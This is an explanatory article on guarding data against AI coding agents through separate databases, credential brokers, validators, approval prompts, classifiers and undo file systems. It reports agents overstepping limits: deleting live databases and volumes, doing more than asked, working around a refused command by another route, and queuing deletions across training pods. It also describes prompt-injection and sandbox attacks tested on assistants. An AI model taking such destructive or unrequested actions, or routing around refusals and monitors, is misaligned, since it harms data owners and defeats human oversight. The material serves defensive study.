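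In a separate development environment, the agent has full rights over its own database and no credential for the live one. The programmer creates this database with the same tables as the live one, fills it with invented orders, and puts only its address in the agent's configuration. The live password stays on the server that runs the shop. The agent writes each change to the database's structure as a migration file, and a deployment step that the agent doesn't control applies the file to the live database.

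Some database hosts make this separation easier by offering branches. A branch is a copy of a database that changes independently of the original, so an agent can try a migration on realistic data. A branch of live data also contains customers' personal details. The agent should not have access to the key that creates branches if that key can also delete the original database.

After the SaaStr deletion, Replit introduced separate development and production databases, at first as a beta feature, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit's *Development and production* describes the current arrangement, in which the agent can edit the development database. When the owner publishes the application, Replit applies that database's structural changes, including deleted columns and tables, to the production database.

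A deletion can therefore still reach live data, only later. If the agent removes an apparently unused column from the development database, it destroys only test values at first, but the next publication deletes the column from the production database too. The owner has until then to notice, which is better than losing the data at once.

Publishing also leaves out grants and procedures, and Replit has limited support for roles. A programmer who set up the three roles in the development database would have to set them up again in production.

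Separate databases also make ordinary development commands safe to use. Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* names `prisma db push` and `drizzle-kit push --force`, which change a database to match the structure described in the code and delete any data that no longer fits. Losing that data does no harm in a development database. Prisma also concedes that older versions of its tool suggested a full reset whenever they couldn't manage the database's state.

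Advice protects only the people who follow it. A month after the SaaStr deletion, Supabase published *The Vibe Coder's Guide to Supabase Environments* (Prashant, 2025), which explains separate environments to people who build software mainly by instructing an AI. Almost a year later, the developer in Antipov's report connected an agent directly to his live Supabase database and lost its contents. Replit's change is stronger because it gives new applications a separate production database by default.

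### A broker that holds the credential

Some tasks need live data. An agent that handles refunds, for example, has to look up a real order and mark it. A broker makes this possible without giving the agent a password. It is a small program that holds the credential and accepts only certain requests:

1. The agent's program sends the broker a request such as "mark order 1041 as deleted".
2. The broker checks that the request has an allowed form and breaks no limit.
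3. The broker logs in to the database with its own credential and calls the procedure.
4. The broker returns the result to the agent's program, without the password.

The broker has to run under a different account or on a different machine, because otherwise generated code could read the password from the broker's files.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker for web requests and for commands sent to remote computers over SSH. The broker ties each permission to one session, so a copied permission doesn't work in another, and it keeps a log that reveals tampering. The paper presents a prototype and a plan for evaluating it, but no results.

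Some brokers hide a key from the agent without limiting what the key can do. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a design for healthcare that puts a proxy beside the agent's container. The container holds no keys, and the proxy adds the right one to each outgoing request. This addresses an audit finding that the system's own agents had credentials scattered across start-up scripts, workspace `.env` files and configuration files that any user could read.

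The proxy in *Caging the Agents* limits how many requests the agent sends, how large they are and where they go. Neither it nor Claude Code's placeholder credentials would stop a request to delete a database volume. To prevent that, the broker has to accept only listed operations and leave deletion off the list. The programmer then has to write a rule for every operation the agent may need, which takes much more work than setting up a proxy that forwards requests.

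### Narrow and short-lived tokens

An agent can also hold a token that grants few permissions. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a service that issues such tokens when one agent passes work to another. Each new token covers only the delegated task, expires soon and works only for the agent that receives it. The service checks the token at every tool call, and cancelling a token also cancels all the tokens derived from it.

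For preventing accidents, limiting what a token can do matters more than limiting how long it lasts. A short-lived token would have helped at PocketOS, where the agent found an old token in an unrelated file. But the deletion took nine seconds, and even a token that expires after 15 minutes lasts a hundred times as long. An agent that legitimately receives a fresh token with permission to delete volumes can still delete the wrong one before the token expires. Tying the token to one agent doesn't prevent this either, because the authorized agent is the one making the mistake.

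How narrow a token can be depends on the platform. Amazon Web Services lets customers write policies for individual operations and resources. At DataTalks.Club, Grigorev could have given his agent a read-only role, which is enough for `terraform plan`. A role that could delete everything except databases would have saved the course records, though `terraform destroy` could still have removed the servers.

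According to The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, Railway's narrowest ordinary token can do anything within one environment of one project, so customers could not use such a token to run code without also giving it the right to delete data there. Even if Crane had used this token for his script that managed web addresses in production, it could still have deleted the production volume. It would have helped only if he had kept the script to an environment without important data.

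After the incident, Abdelwahab did not announce permissions for individual operations. Tokens for Railway's MCP server are short-lived, however, and the user chooses which workspaces and projects they cover. Railway's administrators can also mark an environment as restricted, which hides its logs and settings, including any passwords stored there, from ordinary team members. Another feature, Guardrails, lets administrators forbid certain actions for those members, but its two policies cover public web addresses and network connections, not deletion. Railway's main change, delaying the deletion of volumes, limits the damage but does not narrow anyone's rights.

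Newer proposals try to replace broad keys. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) would keep each agent's key in hardware that can't release it, use a separate credential for each service and require a person to sign a statement of what the agent may do. It could work alongside existing login standards, so services could adopt it gradually. But under any of these schemes, an agent can request less than full access only if the service offers narrower permissions.

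### Splitting the agent

Other designs divide the agent itself, usually to stop prompt injection. *Twin Agent* (2026) defines a strict form in which a privileged agent can take important actions but never sees text from untrusted sources. A quarantined agent reads that text but can't take those actions. It returns its findings in a sealed form that the privileged agent can't read, and an ordinary program opens them only when it carries out the action.

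In the web shop, the privileged agent would first decide to mark one order. The quarantined agent would then read the customer's message and extract an order number, which the program would insert into the request. Instructions hidden in the message could change which order the agent marks but couldn't turn the request into a command to drop a table. The privileged agent has to plan before it knows what the message contains, so its plan for one order no longer fits if the customer writes that two orders arrived damaged. Looser versions pass a restricted summary to the privileged agent, which makes it more flexible but gives an attacker a small chance to influence it.

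*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a design in which a planner reads untrusted text and proposes actions, and a worker with more rights executes those that pass a check. The worker sees only labelled summaries. Because the planner reads untrusted text, an attacker can influence the plan, so the protection depends on the check between the planner and the worker.

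*L3M* (2026) separates writing a program from running it. One agent writes the program, a gate approves that exact version, and a different agent runs it. In one example, the stage that fetches packages can reach the internet, but the stages that build and run the program can't. The agent that runs the program can't alter it and can write only to a new, empty folder. A calculation run this way has nothing valuable to delete, but a test suite that needs a database still needs one that it can safely empty.

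A second agent's approval adds little protection if the first agent can influence it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) starts from the rule that no single party should both propose and approve a sensitive operation, and cites a warning that the rule fails when agents can route approvals through one another.

Dividing an agent by what it reads also does little to prevent accidents such as the shop's `npm test`. The risk there depends on which rights the part that runs the code has, so using two agents instead of one adds no safety if both share the owner's password.

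### Parallax

Fokou's design, Parallax, takes all direct access to the computer away from the model. The model runs in a process that can't read files, start programs or contact any address except the language model service and a second process, called the engine. The engine carries out tool calls after a validator has checked them in up to four tiers:

1. A written policy allows or denies an action by its type and target, or sends it to a later tier.
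2. Pattern rules and a small trained classifier look for signs of an attack.
3. A different language model, which sees the proposed action but none of the conversation, judges unclear cases.
4. A person decides the rest, and the engine treats silence for five minutes as a refusal.

If a tier fails, the engine blocks the action. At each startup, the model's process tries several things it shouldn't be able to do, such as writing a file, and the program stops if any of them succeeds. Without this check, a sandbox that had silently failed would look the same as a working one.

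To test the validator, Fokou bypassed the model and sent harmful tool calls straight to the engine, as if an attacker fully controlled the model. The results were:

| Setting | Harmful calls blocked | Legitimate calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No validator | 0 of 280 | Not tested |
| Default | 277 of 280 | 0 of 50 |
| Maximum security | 280 of 280 | 18 of 50 |

The three harmful calls that passed under the default setting deleted a temporary file, sent data to a plausible web address and listed the environment variables, which often include passwords. Under the maximum setting, the classifier caused 14 of the 18 wrong refusals. It had learned to recognise prompt injection in text, and it misclassified ordinary file contents and emails as attacks. Checks by the classifier or the second model typically took about two seconds, while checks against the written policy took less than a millisecond.

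The 98.9% block rate probably overstates how well the validator would block new attacks. The first version of the policy had gaps, and Fokou closed them with new rules and 17 new attack patterns before reporting these results, so the rules had already been fitted to the kinds of attack in the test. The validator wrongly refused none of the 50 legitimate calls, but its true rate of wrong refusals could still be as high as about 6%, which would interrupt a session of 100 calls about six times.

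The harmful calls were also fairly obvious. In preliminary runs, three models, including the small and fairly old Llama 3.1 8B, refused all of them even without the validator. In the incidents where people lost their databases, the agents ran the commands without refusing. The test doesn't show how the validator would handle `make test` in a project whose tests share the live database. It measured single calls, so it also doesn't show how many whole tasks an agent could still finish.

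The most important gap for this topic, which Fokou acknowledges, is that the validator checks the command `python script.py` but doesn't read the script. Parallax separates the model from the tools, but once the validator allows a program that the model has written, the program runs in an engine with full access to the computer. To protect the orders, the design needs a limit on the program itself, such as a read-only database role.

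### Agents compared with operating systems

Pirch and colleagues treat an agent's model as an operating system treats a user, who may make mistakes or be tricked. The harness corresponds to the kernel, tools to system calls, and skills to programs. An operating system enforces its rules in the kernel, which a user's programs can't change. But in all four assistants the researchers examined, the code that controls access to files had no more privilege than the code that processes incoming messages.

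The researchers tried 16 attacks, though some didn't apply to every assistant. An attacker could only send messages or supply a skill. Before each test, the researchers reset a virtual machine to the same saved state. A monitor in the operating system recorded what happened, so the result didn't depend on the assistant's own report. They tried each attack up to three times and counted it as successful if it worked once.

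| Assistant | Approach | Successful attacks | Attacks on the sandbox that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features, no sandbox by default | 16 of 16 | 5 of 5 |
| IronClaw | Security first, tools in WebAssembly | 7 of 12 | 1 of 5 |
| Nanobot | Very little code, sandbox switched on | 7 of 15 | 0 of 5 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a restricted container | 11 of 16 | 1 of 5 |

The five sandbox attacks tried to change the assistant's code or settings, or to read its instructions, environment variables or stored credentials. The three sandboxed assistants resisted nearly all of them. They did much worse at keeping one user or skill from accessing another's data. In all four assistants, one user could obtain another user's secret, and in the three where the test applied, one skill could read another skill's file. NemoClaw's container protected the computer from the assistant, but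 it did not separate the users and skills inside.

Privilege separation within an agent also helps protect data from deletion. If two skills share a workspace and one stores a database password there, the other can use it. An attacker could also erase log entries in three of the four assistants, which would make a later deletion harder to investigate.

The main tests used an open model, Qwen3.5. Switching to GPT-5.5 cut the number of successful attacks on OpenClaw from all 16 to 5, but on IronClaw only from 7 to 6. Pirch and colleagues conclude that the model matters little for a substantial part of the attacks. That holds for IronClaw, but on OpenClaw the stronger model refused most of them. The researchers didn't adapt their OpenClaw attacks to GPT-5.5, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

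The study excludes coding agents, on the grounds that their makers control their environments more tightly. None of its attacks deletes a database. It used the recommended settings and tested only direct attacks. Because it compares four finished products that differ in many ways, it can't show how much any one protection contributes. It supports the general claim that partial protection leaves gaps, but its success counts don't estimate how often agents lose data.

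### The costs

The least disruptive measure is to remove credentials that a task doesn't need. Goel's agent completed just as many tasks without them, though none of those tasks depended on the credentials. Wang and colleagues saw little harm under checks that included limited credentials, and they suggest keeping production credentials in an account that the agent can't use.

Privilege separation takes more work when the task itself needs destructive rights. An agent with `code_reader` can prepare a migration but can't apply it, so a person or a deployment service has to do the last step. Cleaning up old cloud resources is harder to divide, because deletion is the task. In that case, the owner can limit the agent to resources with a certain label, if the platform allows it and someone has labelled them correctly.

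Privilege separation also needs ongoing maintenance. Each new table needs grants, the development database has to keep the same structure as the live one, and a broker needs a new rule for every new operation. A company can assign this work to someone, but a person working alone has to do it alongside their development work. In that case the `shop_owner` password usually ends up on the same laptop as the agent, and a sandbox has to keep the agent from reading it.

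Standard tools would reduce the work, but the 2026 survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* finds that agent software still handles secrets in improvised ways. Goel adds that tokens with narrow permissions need a system to manage them and can complicate workflows. If a narrow credential keeps blocking legitimate work, users are likely to replace it with a broad one, just as some turned off sandboxes that got in the way.

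For a small project like the web shop, a second database and a read-only role are probably still worth the effort. They take perhaps an afternoon to set up and protect the live orders from every program the agent writes, including test suites whose effects nobody has checked. A broker or a divided agent makes more sense when the agent must regularly change live data or read messages from strangers.

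## Approval prompts, automatic checks and undo

Some jobs require destructive rights, since a migration eventually has to change the live database and a cleanup has to delete files. A sandbox or read-only role can't protect the data without blocking these jobs. The owner can instead have a person or a program check each action first, or make sure she can undo it afterwards.

### What an approval prompt shows

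Suppose the shop's agent tries to run `python3 setup.py`. The harness displays that command and waits for the programmer to allow or refuse it, but it doesn't display the script, so she can't tell from the prompt what the script will change. Zhong and colleagues give this command as an example of a prompt that looks routine, although approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. `cargo build`, which builds Rust programs, has the same problem. If one of the project's packages is malicious, its build script can copy the programmer's key for logging in to other computers, and the prompt will still show only `cargo build`.

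Long commands can be just as hard to judge. When Zhong and colleagues told Codex to replace one word in a file outside the project, it asked for approval of a shell script that checked that the file existed, replaced the word and searched for the result. The prompt also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, the editing command in the middle of the script. Accepting that offer would have let the agent edit any file in place without asking.

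*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 survey of approval designs, finds that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, the format with the least information. The most informative prompts accompany file edits and show which lines a change would add or remove. The harness can show this for an edit tool because what the tool will write is known in advance, but it can't do so for a program that hasn't run yet.

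A useful prompt for the shop's `npm test` would show that the command empties every table in the live database and that the last backup is from 2 a.m. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. To include this information, a harness would have to read the test configuration and query the database host for the time of the last backup.

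Participants in that study also described agents that did more than asked without breaking any permission rule. After a refusal, agents look for another way to finish the task. If the programmer refuses `rm orders_old.js` because she wants to keep the file, the agent may treat the refusal as applying only to the `rm` command.

### How often people approve, and how well

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to figures Anthropic published in March 2026, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published that August. These rates don't prove carelessness, because if one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of prompts.

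The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do object when they have something substantial to read. But a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command.

Anthropic also tested people on commands known to be dangerous. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automatic check, described later in this section, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands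 (89%).

The testers had no data of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The decline over a session fits approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing many of them. But people who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic published the results to justify making the automatic check its default. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these weaknesses to explain easily.

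Prompts in plain language may work better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Each prompt described the action, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet, instead of showing a command. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, but 12 of 34 approved the deletion of the timesheet.

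A second group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as deletion. Their rate of blocking overreach was 20 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 29 people prompted about the timesheet, 17 let the assistant delete it.

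### What approval costs

Checking every action took little time in Yan's simulation, where people who did so completed 94.1% of the required actions in 142 seconds of reviewing. Another group, which saw prompts only for actions that a model had not cleared, completed 96.9% in 120 seconds. These participants were waiting for the prompts, but a programmer who leaves an agent running overnight may find in the morning that it stopped at the first prompt.

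The burden of approval prompts depends on how many there are and whether anyone answers them. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests designs that tie an approval to the effect of an agent's call. Agents completed all 97 ordinary tasks with an average of 0.75 prompts per task, but simulated approvers answered the prompts immediately. With an assumed level of approver fatigue added, fewer prompts improved security only if the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered.

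Limiting permissions in advance can also prevent an agent from finishing. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested models that predict which permissions a task needs. One model withheld a necessary permission in 11% of tasks, and another did so in 21%. The agent then has to ask the user for more access or fail. Waiting for confirmation also kept one model from finishing most of its tasks in the rebuilt incidents.

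### Command filters

Command filters judge a command by its text. Suppose the programmer writes one that stops any command containing `rm`, `delete` or `drop`, in capitals or not:

| Command | Does the filter stop it? | What the command does |
|---|---|---|
| `echo 'rm -rf /' > notes.md` | Yes | Writes a line of text to a file |
| `grep 'DROP TABLE' old.sql` | Yes | Searches a file |
| `: > orders.csv` | No | Empties the file |
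| `git clean -fd` | No | Deletes files that Git doesn't track |
| `npm test` | No | Depends on the project's configuration |

The first command can also destroy data, but not because of the `rm` in it. The `>` replaces whatever `notes.md` contained before.

A longer list of patterns would catch `git clean -fd`, but it wouldn't settle the last row, because the same command is harmless in one project and disastrous in another. A single shell line can also join several commands with `&&`, a semicolon or a pipe, so a filter that approves a command by its first word may also approve whatever follows.

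Strict command filters get in the way of ordinary work. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health describes compiling lists of approved commands by hand and watching the harness reject piped ones. Users often respond with very broad rules. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands as of June 2026. It says 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

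Filters are still useful against known dangers because they are fast and give the same answer every time. A rule that stopped any command containing `volumeDelete` would have blocked the request that deleted PocketOS's database, but someone would have had to think of writing that rule beforehand.

### Labels on destructive tools

A harness can also use the "destructive" labels on Model Context Protocol tools to determine when to prompt for approval, but these labels are only hints from whoever wrote the server.

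Even an accurate label describes the tool, not each call. `delete_rows` always deletes, so its label fits every call, but `execute_sql` runs both `SELECT`, which only reads, and `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a table. If the harness relies on the label, it prompts the programmer for every query, even harmless ones, and the programmer may soon approve them all without reading them.

Yan tested how well a language model could work out a tool's effects from its name, description and list of inputs. The model sorted 120 tools into categories such as reading, deleting and spending, and Yan compared its choices with those of three human annotators. When Yan simulated a rule forbidding one category, the model let through 14% of the tools in that category and stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary stops to 7%. Yan concludes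 that the method isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. The test used ordinary descriptions, so a server that gave false ones would probably cause more misses.

### Written rules and decision models

A more flexible check uses a model to apply a written policy to each call. Beno (2026) tested this in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* using decision models, which take a description of a situation and a list of questions, and return a probability for each question instead of text. Beno works for Agent Approve, which is building such a check into its product.

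The policy has a rule for each kind of risky action. The rule on permanent deletion covers actions that delete or clear files, folders, database records or stored objects "instead of moving them to a recoverable trash". Examples include `rm` on any target, even generated files that the project can rebuild, as well as `DELETE` statements, `terraform destroy`, cutting a file to zero bytes and emptying the trash. The rule does not cover dry runs, moves to the trash or text that only mentions a deletion command. Separate rules cover Git history and files overwritten with new content.

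In one version of the rule, an action counts as permanent deletion even if a backup was made earlier. The rule therefore identifies destructive operations, whether or not they can be reversed. This is sensible for a check that has access only to the call, since a `DELETE` statement contains no information about backups.

Beno compared four ways of writing the rules:

1. a one-sentence definition,
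2. the definition with examples and counterexamples,
3. the same text with the names of commands and tools replaced by general descriptions,
4. the same boundaries written as ordinary paragraphs.

The main test used 1,108 invented tool calls, labelled against 23 rules that normally block an action or ask the user. In each cell below, the first figure is for the definition alone and the second for the definition with examples:

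| Model | Hazards detected | False alarms per rule | Harmless actions interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 89.3%, 98.2% | 2.49%, 0.83% | 30.6%, 4.8% |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 89.3%, 98.6% | 1.15%, 0.53% | 11.5%, 6.3% |
| OpenAI Decisions | 87.0%, 98.5% | 2.70%, 1.24% | 21.8%, 11.5% |
| Clef Flash | 54.0%, 80.1% | 0.46%, 0.70% | 12.3%, 11.1% |

Small error rates add up because the model checks every action against 23 rules, and a single false alarm interrupts the action. If Jev's false alarms, at 2.49% per rule, were independent across rules, they would interrupt about 44% of harmless actions. The actual rate was 30.6% because some actions set off several false alarms at once.

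Examples improved detection in all 23 models that Beno could test this way, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points. Removing the names hardly affected the ten strongest models but lowered detection by 2 to 10 points in six weaker ones. The prose version worked about as well as the lists for three strong models but less well for Clef Flash. The strong models seem to recognise the commands already and to need a precise statement of what counts.

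Part of the gain comes from matching the test's convention. A sensible reader of the one-sentence definition might consider deleting a folder of generated files harmless, but the test would count that as a miss. Beno acknowledges that some of these misses may be defensible readings. Models wrote and labelled the cases, and people reviewed only a separate development set before the test.

The interruption rate also leaves out the common annoyance of an agent being blocked from deleting a folder of generated files. Coding agents delete such folders routinely, and the recommended setting blocks permanent deletion. The rate covers only actions that break none of the 23 rules, so stopping `rm -rf` on one of these folders counts as a correct detection.

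The results give little evidence of how well the models judge `npm test`, because the main test gave them the command and basic facts such as the working folder, but not the project's configuration. When the call alone wasn't enough to decide a label, Beno marked that label as unknown and left it out of the scores. Cutting off long calls after 16 kilobytes also reduced detection. Ten models that had caught every hazard in the full versions of these calls caught only 65.2% after the cut, although only 20 of the test calls were that long.

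### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode applies a broader test, which is whether the user authorised the action. It doesn't check file reads or edits to files inside the project. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files outside the project go to a classifier, a language model that approves or blocks them. The classifier has two stages, which Anthropic described in March. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the same information before deciding.

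The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve an action, or the tools' output, which could contain injected instructions. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can judge the script because its text was in an earlier tool call.

An existing script is harder to judge. Suppose the agent reads in the shop's README that the tests share the live database. Under the March design, the classifier doesn't receive this warning because it is tool output. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context. For example, it now receives the repository's current status before a Git command that could discard uncommitted work.

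Anthropic has published these error rates:

| Test | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by employees, March | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% |
| Real actions that went too far, March | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data out, March | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands shown to testers, August | 1,053 | Missed 11% |
| Invented attacks, after improvements, August | Not given | Missed 7% |

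The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to the accidents in the case reports, because it was measured on actions from real sessions. It is based on nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to a project's code), the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the history on the server. A similar mistake in the shop would be to treat "tidy up the database" as permission to drop a table.

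The seven leading models in Beno's test missed about 1% of hazardous actions when given examples. Anthropic's classifier had a miss rate about 17 times as high, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the classifier also had to decide whether someone had asked for the action, while the models only had to recognise its type. The false alarm rates aren't comparable either, since Beno deliberately included harmless calls that looked dangerous.

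Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the test with paid testers, but users chose their own mode, possibly based on the work they were doing. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they aren't rates of harm in ordinary use.

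Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection for Anthropic, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Attacks on the latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with permission checks switched off, so the test shows little about how much protection the classifier adds. Willison (2026) wants more independent confirmation and suggests testing with a malicious package.

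There is less independent evidence on accidents. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests to manage servers and software. In each request, the user's aim was clear, but the target or the possible damage was not. Yan summarizes the study as finding that automatic permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for its Pro, Max and Team plans in August, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that newer versions start in it on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It says that teams using auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, though teams that adopted it may already have been more productive.

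### Undo for files: YoloFS

A check has to predict what a command will do, while undo lets the command run and then reverses whatever it got wrong. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system (the part of an operating system that stores and finds files) that can undo any change an agent makes on disk. It sits between the agent and the computer's ordinary file system.

**Staged changes.** The agent's changes stay separate until the user accepts them:

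1. Every command from the agent runs with YoloFS as its only route to the computer's files.
2. If the command changes a file, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and changes the copy. If the command deletes a file, YoloFS marks it as absent and leaves the original on the disk.
3. Later commands work with the changed version, so to the agent the changes look real.
4. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and accepts or discards the changes. The agent can do neither.

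After each command, YoloFS records a snapshot that the agent can return to and gives the agent a list of the files the command changed. Agents usually lack this information. If the list contains something unexpected, the agent can go back to the previous snapshot and try another approach.

YoloFS logs every change and marks each snapshot in the log, which it uses to restore earlier states. After going back, it keeps old copies of changed files and the abandoned part of the log, so the user can still see what went wrong. OverlayFS, a widely used Linux tool that can also stage changes, needs a new layer for each snapshot, and in the researchers' tests it failed at about 50 snapshots. YoloFS didn't slow down as snapshots accumulated.

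**Access rules.** Undo can't help once a program has read a password, so YoloFS has to control access to files beforehand. Each file or folder has one of five rules: allow everything, allow reading only, ask before writing, ask before any access, or deny. A folder's rule covers everything inside it except files that have their own rule.

When a command tries to access a file whose rule is to ask the user, YoloFS pauses the command and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. The user can decide once or save the answer as a rule. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access. YoloFS can let the command continue with access to that one file, whereas an ordinary sandbox would make the command fail and leave the harness to rerun it with full rights.

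With `cargo build`, for example, the programmer would see a request to read her login key, which is much easier to judge than the build command.

### How well YoloFS worked

Zhong and colleagues gave agents 11 small projects in which a routine command secretly destroyed files, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation or a packaging step that deleted the source code. The destructive code was sometimes in a readable script and sometimes in a compiled program that the agent couldn't easily read.

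Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. Codex asked in all 11 because its sandbox had blocked the command, but its prompts showed the command but not the damage it would cause. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks, without instructions to look for any.

In one of the other three, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original. Claude noticed the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment. In the remaining two, it accepted rewritten configuration files as expected changes. YoloFS still held all these changes for the user, who could have discarded them. Zhong and colleagues didn't test whether people would notice them in the final review, and a tired user could accept a long list of changes as readily as a command.

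The second test had 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying a file or searching a folder:

| Setup | Tasks completed | User decisions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of user decisions for Claude Code and matched the figure Codex reached with its sandbox. Real work involves longer tasks than those tested. In a test based on real Linux kernel work, YoloFS's only noticeable delay was an extra 3.5 seconds to save more than 100,000 files at the end.

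YoloFS covers only files that the agent's own commands change. If the shop's `npm test` sends a `DELETE` statement to a database server, the server changes its data outside YoloFS, even if it runs on the same laptop. The deletion would then not appear in the list of changed files. If the shop keeps its orders in an SQLite file instead, the tests would empty only the staged copy. But accepting that copy could overwrite any orders that customers placed in the meantime.

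YoloFS also runs only on Linux, so it couldn't have protected the Windows computer on which Claude Code deleted 48,218 files.

### Undo for databases and cloud storage

Databases have a form of undo called point-in-time recovery. PostgreSQL records every change in a log before it writes the change to the tables. If the owner keeps a full copy of the database and all the logs from the time of the copy onward, she can rebuild the database as it was at any moment since the copy was made.

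Suppose the tests empty the shop's tables at 2:05 p.m. The programmer restores the last full copy into a new database and replays the log up to 2:04 p.m. She then adds the orders that customers placed after the accident, which exist only in the damaged database. With only a backup from 2 a.m., she would have lost twelve hours of orders. This method, called point-in-time recovery, takes more storage, and someone has to work out when the damage happened.

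With **delayed deletion**, a service hides a whole database, disk or file at once and destroys it later. Railway, for example, now destroys deleted volumes after 48 hours. Amazon's storage service S3 can keep old versions of files, so that an ordinary deletion only hides the latest one. Permanently deleting an old version requires a separate permission, which the owner can withhold from the agent.

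The delay before a deletion becomes permanent has to be longer than it takes someone to notice the deletion. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 83% of users whose awareness was known noticed the harm immediately, but 10% found out only later. If an agent deletes a volume on Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday, a 48-hour delay will have run out. A longer delay costs more, and customers who ask a shop to erase their personal data can reasonably expect it to disappear eventually.

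Backups must be out of reach of the agent's credential. At PocketOS, the request that deleted the volume also made its backups unavailable to the customer. A small company runs a similar risk if it keeps the key to its backup storage on the programmer's laptop and that key can delete as well as upload. A Python program written by the agent can then destroy the backups too.

It is safer for a different computer, with its own account, to collect the data every night using a read-only database role. The agent's computer then needs no key to the backup storage. The backup job should also keep copies from many days, because if it keeps only the latest one, it will replace a good backup with a copy of the empty tables the night after the accident. An untested backup may not work, so Grigorev now restores his automatically every night.

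### What no undo covers

Restoring the data doesn't reverse every effect of losing it. If the shop's orders disappear for an afternoon, nobody packs the parcels due that day. PocketOS's data was later recovered, but its customers had already had to serve people collecting cars that Saturday with no record of the bookings.

Other effects reach outside the systems the owner controls. An agent can't take back an email that someone has read or a public post that someone has copied. Reversing a payment requires the bank's agreement. The owner can replace a leaked password, but can't erase what a stranger has already learned from the customer records it protected.

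Stopping a program can also destroy unsaved work. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked an agent inside the company from stopping processes across about 2,000 pods, which are groups of running programs. The agent had also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of graphics processors while they were training AI models. A training run can restart from its last saved state, but it loses the computation done since then.
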